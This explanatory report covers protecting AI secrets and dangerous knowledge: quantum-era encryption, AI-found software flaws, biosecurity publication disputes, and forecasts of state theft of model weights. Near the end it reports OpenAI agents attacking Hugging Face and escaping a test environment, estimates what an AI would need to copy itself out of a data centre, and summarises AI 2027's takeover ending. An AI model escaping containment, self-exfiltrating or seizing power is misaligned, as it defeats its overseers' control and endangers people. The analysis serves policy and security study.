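The agencies may not have meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Both statements refer to cryptography currently in use, but Anthropic and the review group found no practical danger to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that the NSA referred to several companies and left its advice on the lattice-based standards unchanged. Either an unpublished discovery or loose wording in the statements would explain all this.

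If AI companies do have unpublished ways to break codes, those methods need protection too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that someone could steal them. A method that can be described in a few pages would be as hard to contain as any other algorithmic insight.

### Why intercepted data stays at risk

A spy can copy an encrypted message today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. Better encryption protects only messages sent after the upgrade. A secret is at risk if:

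Years until the upgrade + years the secret must last > years until someone can break the old encryption

Suppose a laboratory needs four years to upgrade its encryption, and its current encryption will be breakable in 12. A message sent just before the upgrade will be eight years old when a spy can read it. A training method that rivals would have discovered within eight months is worthless by then. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen could be as useful to a terrorist as on the day they were sent. The value of model weights is harder to judge, because an eight-year-old model would be far behind the frontier but might still help someone build a weapon.

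AI could shorten the 12 years without warning if a model finds a better attack on the old encryption. The laboratory could not recall messages that spies had already copied. This is a reason to start the upgrade with systems that carry long-lived secrets, and to keep the most dangerous information off networks.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must use it for key agreement by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. Key agreement is more urgent because a spy who records encrypted messages in 2026 can read them if he breaks the key exchange in 2040, whereas a forged signature is useful only while people still trust that kind of signature.

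### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both the software's owner and an intruder. The intruder has the advantage of needing only one flaw, while defenders, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, have to patch them all. Finding a flaw is also often quicker than fixing it everywhere. WannaCry, for example, spread through a flaw that already had a patch. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours, which many can't do.

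Defenders have advantages too. They can search their code before they release it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave large technology companies early access to Mythos Preview and committed up to $100 million in credits. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then repaired.

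Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the writer Drew Breunig's argument that defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. That would disadvantage small organisations, but they mostly use software that someone else maintains. If a thousand companies use the same program, they can share the cost of searching it for flaws. Attackers can spread their costs too, since a flaw in that program would let them into all thousand companies.

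Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Software flaws are one of their examples. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker can use the flaws it finds that the defender has not fixed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 90% of them |
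|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 |

At first, better searching helps the attacker, because many flaws are known to only one side. Once each side finds more than half of all the flaws, further progress helps the defender. This benefit depends heavily on repairs. A defender who leaves one flaw in ten unfixed still has 11 open flaws when both sides can find almost everything, and an intruder may need only one. Nobody knows where real software falls in this table. New code, including code written by AI, also keeps adding flaws.

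The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and whoever searches first has the advantage. With complete overlap, a defender who searched first and fixed everything it found would leave the attacker no flaws, rather than the 25 in the middle row. In tests of hacking ability, AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If only defenders can use the best closed models, they therefore have a head start of roughly four to seven months. They would lose it if someone stole the weights on the day the model was finished.

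Mathematically verifying software could remove the need to search for some kinds of flaw. Developers write a precise description of what a program should do, then prove that the code always does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes such a proof for the core of a small operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took some 20 person-years. At the same rate, the 20 million lines in the core of Linux would take about 46,000 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work, and defenders would not need to trust the AI, because an ordinary program can check the proof.

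A proof covers only what the description includes. If the description doesn't say that a program must not reveal a password through its timing, the proof may not rule out that leak. Verified software also doesn't stop an insider, a bribed supplier or a thief with a stolen password.

Events since April 2026 don't settle the question either. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. That is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little from it about what attackers could do if they removed a model's safeguards.

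In the next few years, attackers will probably gain most against organisations that are slow to patch, including hospitals and local governments. A leading AI developer is in a much better position because it has money and skilled engineers, and can use a new model to search its own systems for software flaws before anyone outside has access to the model. But that advantage is smallest against a state with comparable models, and getting better at finding flaws does little to stop an employee who already has access to the weights.

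## Evidence on protecting dangerous biological knowledge

Biology has no equivalent of an AI model's weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers while still selling the model's answers. Much of biology's dangerous knowledge is in journals and public databases, and people at thousands of universities, companies and health agencies need it to develop vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Bostrom (2011) noted in *Information Hazards* that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus were already public.

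Scientists also have strong reasons to publish. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that funders increasingly require researchers to release their data, and that universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. Given these pressures, and because nobody can recall a result once it is published, the most important security decision in biology is often whether to produce or publish the result at all.

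### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom divided information hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop without the details. Simply showing that something is possible can help others repeat it, as it did in the Nth Country Experiment. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which saves an attacker from searching through many ways of doing harm.

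Access controls protect data much better than they protect ideas, and they can make an attention hazard worse by showing an attacker what the defenders fear. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. Japan inferred that biological weapons were useful from Western countries' public renunciation of them in the Geneva Protocol, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

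Good defensive work creates attention hazards. Zabel and Muehlhauser described a list of gaps in countermeasures, which would save an attacker the work of finding them. They say concern about such hazards makes it harder for them and the groups they fund to study biological risks. They also report that national security specialists widely believe some states still run biological weapons programmes. A small research group has little chance of keeping its files from those states' hackers.

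A state may not need the files, though. Lewis and colleagues argue that a sophisticated attacker will probably discover an easy fact without help, so publishing it does little harm if only a few such attackers exist. But publishing it can be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them would never have thought of it. A result is also more dangerous if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a weapon than if several hard pieces are still missing.

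### Three disputes over publication

In October 2005 the journal Nature published the full genome of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Science published a companion paper on a reconstructed version of the virus and its effects on mice. Some critics feared that terrorists would use the sequence. Von Bubnoff reported in Nature that others thought the work itself might start a pandemic.

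The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, unanimously supported publishing the papers on the 1918 influenza virus. Fauci and Gerberding, who headed the two federal agencies responsible for infectious disease research and disease control, argued in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005) that anyone with the means could already use the techniques, and that the benefits would "far outweigh any theoretical risks". Even so, last-minute objections from the government nearly stopped publication, according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012).

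The board was less comfortable in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over that figure, because doctors may have missed many mild cases. American Scientist says the altered viruses were no more lethal than seasonal flu. But Fouchier had called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

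*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication. The board wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would still have received everything. Three months later the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12–6 to publish the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers were published in 2012.

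Fouchier had presented his results at a conference before the board first voted, and the dispute then made them famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy draw attention to the information and show attackers which methods experts fear. US policy has since focused on which experiments to fund. The researchers paused this kind of work for a year from January 2012, and in October 2014 the government stopped funding some of it while it wrote new rules.

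A 2013 US rule allowed federal health funding to be used to make an enhanced H5N1 virus only if that virus could also evolve naturally. Epstein criticises the government's 2024 policy for omitting this principle. An example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose a virus has a 1% chance each year of causing a pandemic naturally, and a 0.1% chance of causing one through an attack or accident. Publishing research on it raises the second figure to 0.3%, but helps defenders reduce the harm from any pandemic the virus causes. The total chance rises from 1.1% to 1.3%, so publication is worthwhile if it reduces the harm by more than about 15%. If the virus could never arise naturally, the total would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and publication would have to reduce the harm by more than two-thirds.

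Smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, is close to the second case. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had ordered commercially. PLOS ONE published the work in January 2018. The company that funded the work wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, to which most younger people have no immunity. Defenders replied that scientists had already shown this kind of work was possible in 2002, when they built poliovirus from its published sequence.

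No known attack or outbreak has resulted from these papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. The 1918 papers have been public for 21 years, the H5N1 papers for 14 and the horsepox paper for nearly nine, or about 44 years in total. If each set carried a 1% chance a year of leading to an attack, there would still be a 64% chance of no attack so far. A 1% annual chance of someone releasing a pandemic virus would be an enormous risk. The benefits are also hard to measure, since nobody knows which vaccines or warnings would have been delayed without the papers.

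### Whether information is the bottleneck

Withholding instructions protects people only if an attacker who had them could carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in 2025 on tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out which materials to request.

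Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Most people in both groups failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory and free access to published information, so lack of information was not the only obstacle for novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

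AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

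Some of the AI models' weaknesses may already be out of date. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, but Hong and colleagues note that newer tools designed for biology make fewer such errors. The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, when the trial was more than half over, so it can't show what a novice could do with the much more capable models of 2026.

The study also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The work was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to carry out a whole project. But participants worked alone, for four hours a day, and could not ask an expert for help.

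The trial also weakens the argument that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices. In the internet-only group, 55% learned to keep human cells alive, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor, and five people completed the whole core sequence. Withholding information probably matters most against people who already have laboratory skills but lack a particular idea or piece of data. A trial with trained virologists would provide better evidence about them, but its results could be an information hazard.

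### Restricting new data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for information that could be used to train an AI model to design dangerous pathogens. The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
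| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern; covers nearly all biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more contagious, harmful or hard to treat | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
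| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Advance screening, as well as the secure environment |

In the secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and receive only checked results. RAND recommends a similar arrangement for model weights at SL3. The case for secure environments became stronger in April 2026, when someone offered data about UK Biobank's volunteers for sale on a Chinese e-commerce site. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting researchers and their institutions is not enough, because an approved researcher who can download a file can also leak it.

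Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing such data. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI. The five levels are still largely untested. Bloomfield and colleagues call them hypotheses and accept that the levels would need to change if models could learn dangerous skills from ordinary sequences. They want an independent board to set clear rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because scientists have sometimes waited months for access to restricted genetic data.

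Restrictions on data could slow the response to an outbreak and lead to more deaths. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen that causes a serious outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that officials would probably act too late. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers chose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome would probably have been in the lightly controlled BDL-1, but studies of how the virus enters human cells could have been in the stricter BDL-3 or BDL-4. An automatic exemption for any new human outbreak, which a panel could later narrow, would avoid much of the delay.

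Controlled access does not have to make data less useful to science. Judd (2026) complains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data is already scattered across incompatible systems. A well-run secure service could give approved researchers better data than they have now, though small laboratories would need help to pay for it.

### Leaving data out of AI models

Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, including people, and the model performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

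Researchers, including several of Bloomfield's co-authors, restored some of the lost ability by training Evo 2 further on human viruses. The model became better at predicting unfamiliar viral sequences and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Neither test measures the ability to design a working pathogen, but the experiment shows that excluding data from training offers limited protection if someone can download both the model and the missing data.

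Excluding data and restricting access to it therefore work best together. Keeping the model secret matters less if nobody can get the data needed to restore its dangerous abilities, so publishing the weights could be safer. When the data is already public, developers have to control the finished tool instead. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking who users are and giving them different levels of access according to the tool's risk. These controls no longer work once someone publishes or steals the weights.

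### Screening DNA orders without revealing the list

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually needs to buy DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and investigate any match. Hong and colleagues gave participants the DNA they needed, so their trial doesn't show how much this barrier would hinder a novice.

The list can be an information hazard too. Well-known pathogens add little to it, but an entry for a danger that scientists have predicted and not published would tell an attacker what to make. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, uses cryptography to hide both the list and the customer's order. In simplified form:

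1. The DNA company's computer converts each short piece of the order into a number, *h*, and disguises it with a random secret number, *r*, by calculating *h*^*r*.
2. Several servers, each with only part of a secret key, *k*, together turn this into *h*^(*rk*) without learning *h*.
3. The company's computer removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*.
4. It checks whether *h*^*k* appears in a database of dangerous sequences disguised with the same key.

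The arithmetic uses a number system in which working backwards to find the key, *k*, is impractical. A thief who stole the database without the key could not read the list. The servers never receive the customer's order in readable form. Customers can still learn something from a refusal, so the service has to limit how many sequences anyone can test.

Some DNA synthesis companies do not screen orders at all, which is a bigger problem that secrecy does not solve. Screening software can also miss unfamiliar threats. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that existing software often failed to recognise them. They worked with screening companies on an update before publishing, but the updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

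### The scientists' case for openness

Bostrom worried that openness in AI would intensify a race between developers. Biologists who favor openness worry instead that secrecy may leave defenders less prepared for a disease that could appear anyway.

The best example Lewis and colleagues give of excessive caution is a supposedly new form of botulinum toxin. In 2013 its discoverers withheld the genetic sequence because they believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it. As a result, fewer laboratories could study the toxin or look for a treatment. When other researchers eventually received samples, they found that the discoverers had been wrong about the antitoxins. The case also shows that controlled sharing can work, since the sequence did not have to be public for other laboratories to correct the mistake. Sharing it sooner with more laboratories would still have saved time.

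American Scientist argues that containment fails because scientists talk at conferences, by email and over coffee. This is true of most research, but informal conversations among virologists don't give an outsider a complete method. Slowing the spread of a result can still give defenders time.

The same essay argues that influenza mutates so quickly that nature constantly produces the combinations Kawaoka's team found, which were "only new to us". That gives health agencies a good reason to watch for them, but publication could still help an attacker, who would otherwise have to pick out the dangerous combinations from billions of harmless ones.

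Defenders of openness also distrust the people who would decide what stays secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives officials status and power, which leads them to exaggerate the danger of publication. Scientists are biased in favor of publication because it advances their careers. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want neither scientists nor their funding agencies to have the final say.

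Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have released a patch. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommend disclosing biological hazards in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers, which could mean telling vaccine developers first. But vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and most people waited longer for a dose. A laboratory that tells only vaccine developers about a new danger may have to keep the secret for years, even though the people involved were trained to share their findings.

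## Forecasts, scenario exercises and expert judgement

At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 people who answered a poll agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a leading American AI model before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed (Dean, *Security Forecast*, 2025). Someone who thought the chance was 55% would also have agreed, so the 78% agreement rate is not the group's estimate of the probability. People who attend such a workshop also probably worry about theft more than most engineers do.

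### The theft in *AI 2027*

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. The story's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research, and its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk no longer being able to get in.

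They wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help protect the company. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The theft brings DeepCent almost level with OpenBrain for a few months. Dean estimates that in April 2027 AI makes OpenBrain's research five times as fast as it would otherwise be, and DeepCent's four times. By August the figures are 25 and 10, and by December 1,000 and 200. DeepCent has fewer chips, so it is expected to fall behind again. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes China as staying close enough for an arms race to follow.

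The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI eventually kills off humanity. In the other, the United States slows down and keeps control of its own AI, but bargains with a misaligned Chinese superintelligence, which gets resources in deep space in return for cooperating. China steals Agent-2 in both endings, so comparing them can't show how much difference the theft makes. Without it, the companies might have raced just as hard against a rival six months behind. In January 2026 AI Futures Project published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which China also steals Agent-2. The second scenario repeats the first one's assumption, so it adds no evidence that the theft is likely.

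Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through a specific case even if that case is unlikely. Figures in Dean's notes illustrate how added detail makes a scenario less likely. Ten people at a second workshop, in January 2025, gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of a theft of weights within a month, and a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate site would reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, before 2028. The scenario includes both quick discovery and SL5 by the end of 2027. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be less than 20%, and the scenario contains dozens of other details.

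### The security forecast and the record so far

Dean rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic insights separately, on RAND's scale of one to five, and defines the levels more precisely. A company at level three for weights has a 95% chance of stopping a criminal group or insider who tries to steal a frontier model within two months. For insights, the company must keep the attacker from getting a tenth (about 170 words) of the most important 10 kilobytes of the past month's discoveries.

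| Date | OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's insights | DeepCent's weights | OpenBrain staff with broad access to secrets | Spies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 200 | 1 |
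| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

The forecast for American weights is close to the rating that the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3. Dean also expected American companies to start restricting fast outgoing connections from their data centres in 2026, and Anthropic announced such a change in August.

The Chinese figures look much less accurate. Dean expected the security of Chinese weights to jump from level 1.2 to 3.4 during 2026 because the government would unite the country's developers. But Anthropic said that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still running separate distillation campaigns that summer. Chinese companies were also still publishing strong models for anyone to download, though they may guard unpublished models more carefully.

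The number of spies is the most speculative column. Dean started with 0.5% of staff, roughly his estimate of the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The January 2025 group gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the researchers were selected to avoid this. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, that implies a rate of about 0.36%. That rate would give a 30% chance of at least one spy among 100 people, so the zero in the last row is far from certain.

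AI systems have become good at hacking sooner than Dean expected. He forecast that by December 2026 a model would succeed half the time on hacking tasks that take five top experts five hours, or 25 hours of work in total. In the spring, Mythos Preview was already succeeding about half the time at AISI's 20-hour attack on an undefended network, though the comparison is rough.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that other measures, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 22 months between the scenario's publication and the theft would become 34, moving the theft to early 2028. But the date also depends on the spies' preparation and the company's security, and progress on these need not slow down along with AI research.

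The best American companies were also at most about two months apart, whereas the scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. A spy therefore has several companies worth stealing from and can pick the easiest. If three companies have equally good models and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping a spy out, there is a 51% chance that all three succeed.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

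Public forecasts mostly concern thefts that become known. On 9 May 2026, a small play-money market on Manifold put the chance at 41% that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken the weights of one of its proprietary models. The breach at Fireworks in October would not count, because Fireworks is not one of the four companies.

That price of 41% looks high. A trader pointed out that no theft from a major lab had become known in the market's first two and a half years. If the risk had been constant at the rate the price implies, the chance of going that long without a known theft would have been only 13%. The risk may have been rising, but two automated traders that gave reasons for their bets estimated the chance of a theft at 18% and 25%.

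A low market price would be consistent with the workshop poll. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a state steals a model by some date and, if it does, a 20% chance that the victim finds out and discloses the theft. A market on disclosure should then stand at 12%, even though theft is more likely than not.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines people's predictions, gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights (Metaculus, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 2026). In January 2025, Dean's group thought an AI system would need to manage hacking tasks that take a top team about 300 days before it could copy itself out of a data centre at SL4. The test environment that the agents escaped was probably much less secure than an SL4 data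 centre.

Other questions attract too few people to be informative. In December 2025 Manifold's market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a* stood at 50%, apparently with three traders. Manifold's markets start at 50% by default, so the price probably reflects hardly any thought. The question's background text is more useful. It argues that Russia, which can't make advanced chips, could use the few it has to run copies of a stolen model instead of training its own. In *AI 2027* Russia tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it has not spent years placing spies.

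Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether a Meta language model would be leaked or hacked before 2023, and 57 forecasters gave a median chance of 1%. That model did not leak, but another Meta model, Llama, did about two months after the deadline. The forecasters were right about the question, but their 1% would have misled anyone who used it as a guide to leaks in general.

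State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast, without a probability, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading lab. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 33 came true, but only 2 of the latest 10 did. Most of these forecasts were about products, investment and policy, so neither rate is much help in judging a forecast about theft.

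### What war games can show

About 25 tabletop exercises helped shape *AI 2027*. Participants in these exercises play governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. AI Futures Project compares its work to the US military's games about a war over Taiwan, and offers in *About Us* to run the exercise for other groups.

Scenario games can't measure the chance that a model will be stolen. If players stole a model in 20 out of 25 games, the 80% success rate might match that of real spies, or it might only reflect what the organisers believed. Games with the same organisers and starting point are also not independent tests.

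Games are better at finding problems with a plan. Players at an AI company might discover that nobody on duty at night has the authority to disconnect a data centre, or that the security team doesn't know whom to call in the government. A game can also bring out problems like the spies' choice between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for Agent-2. Announcing security upgrades a year ahead may encourage a spy to act before the upgrades are ready, and a company could learn this from a few games without knowing how likely a theft is.

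### Experts who want much stronger security

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic, says he has imagined many ways the future could go well, and that in almost all of them nobody evil steals the weights of a powerful AI system (interview in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, 2025).

Good security appears in almost every good future, which shows that it may be necessary, but not that improving it would make a good future much more likely. A working electricity supply also appears in almost every good future, and that doesn't show that improving the supply would help much.

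Karnofsky's argument about delay is more useful. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that even the best security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which a large state could easily pay. Karnofsky replied that people often fail at hard things, and that a few months could be enough for the developer to build something better. Imperfect security can therefore still make the stolen model out of date by the time the state gets it. For example, if each attempt at theft takes two months, the state waits four months on average when half the attempts succeed and ten months when one in five does.

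Wiblin also asked whether companies should not train models they can't protect. Karnofsky answered that this would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever. That answer is incomplete, because a pause of a year or two could also give companies time to improve their security. Karnofsky favours minimum security rules for anyone who trains a frontier model, though he says he is not a security expert.

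Jeffrey Ladish, who has experience defending an AI company, put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3 in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He argued that they needed SL5 because the most capable states would make them priority targets. Chinese hackers had already stolen designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure suppliers, although the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs.

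Ladish thought companies' own incentives might take them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but no further. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget, so a company that paid for it when its competitors didn't would fall behind. Nearly three years later, the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are close to what he expected from those incentives. He was also hopeful, because Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people, and because he considered preventing theft one of the easier problems in AI safety, as it needs no new science.

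He added that the people most willing to steal a model are probably under pressure and less likely to be careful with it. This is a reason to expect a thief to be more dangerous than the average developer, though a cautious government might steal a model because it feared the developer would be reckless.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who both worked on RAND's 2024 report, say people from the intelligence community told them that China directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. The figure is second-hand, and most of those attackers presumably have other targets. RAND assumes that a top-priority operation needs about 1,000 specialists, so skill and political priority probably limit such operations more than the number of attackers does.

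Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most specific prediction. In *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, he warned that American companies would leak key AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months if they did not improve their security. He worried about algorithmic insights first, because companies were already developing the methods behind future systems, while the most dangerous model weights did not yet exist. The 24 months ended in June 2026 without public proof that he was right or wrong. Chinese developers were only months behind, which leaks could explain, but so could distillation, published research and the work of their own engineers. He also expected the US government to start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists that forecast as still open.

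### Reasons to discount the alarm

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that freely available models pose only a limited threat of an AI takeover because the best closed models are about six months ahead. Their developers will therefore encounter dangerous abilities first and have time to prepare everyone else. The same reasoning would make most thefts less important too, but it fails if someone steals the best model as soon as it is finished. The thief would then have any dangerous ability without the six-month warning, so anyone who relies on that warning has a strong reason to protect the weights.

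A more cynical objection is that the alarm helps AI companies. Investors are more likely to want a share of a company if they believe its product is so powerful that China will risk a crisis to steal it. Critics of *AI 2027* have compared the scenario to a pitch for OpenAI, which was trying to raise $40 billion when the scenario was published. Fear of Chinese theft also strengthens the case for government help and for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

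The objection explains why companies might talk about Chinese spies, but it doesn't fit everything the experts recommend. A company that paid for SL5 would have less to spend on research, and would be embarrassed to hear that criminals might be able to rob it. Kokotajlo also left OpenAI over safety concerns. A company's general warnings about China therefore deserve more suspicion than a detailed account of its own weaknesses.

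Agreement can also mislead. In the same 80,000 Hours collection, Wiblin suggests that almost everyone would consider strict security for frontier models good or at worst neutral, and the AI policy specialist Tantum Collins agrees. This claim leaves out people who fear that strict secrecy would concentrate power.

### How much weight the judgements can bear

Many of the forecasters and experts have professional ties to one another. Dean had been a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published the report on AI integrity. Ladish had discussed security levels with Nevo and Lahav before his talk, and thanked Lahav's company, now called Irregular. Both polls in Dean's forecast came from workshops at FAR.Labs, whose parent organisation also published Nevo and Lahav's talk. AI Futures Project recommends a RAND fellowship to people who want to get involved.

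People who share information and friends tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent people:

Equivalent number of independent people = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the judgements of ten people had a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, they would provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent judgements. Asking ten more people from the same circle would add almost nothing, but asking a few intelligence officers or Chinese engineers might add a lot.

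Some of these experts have forecast AI progress well. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted $100 million training runs and controls on chip exports, though he expected the controls in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. But predicting technology well is not evidence of skill at predicting espionage, which depends on secret decisions and may stay hidden for decades. None of the experts has a record of theft forecasts that outsiders have checked.

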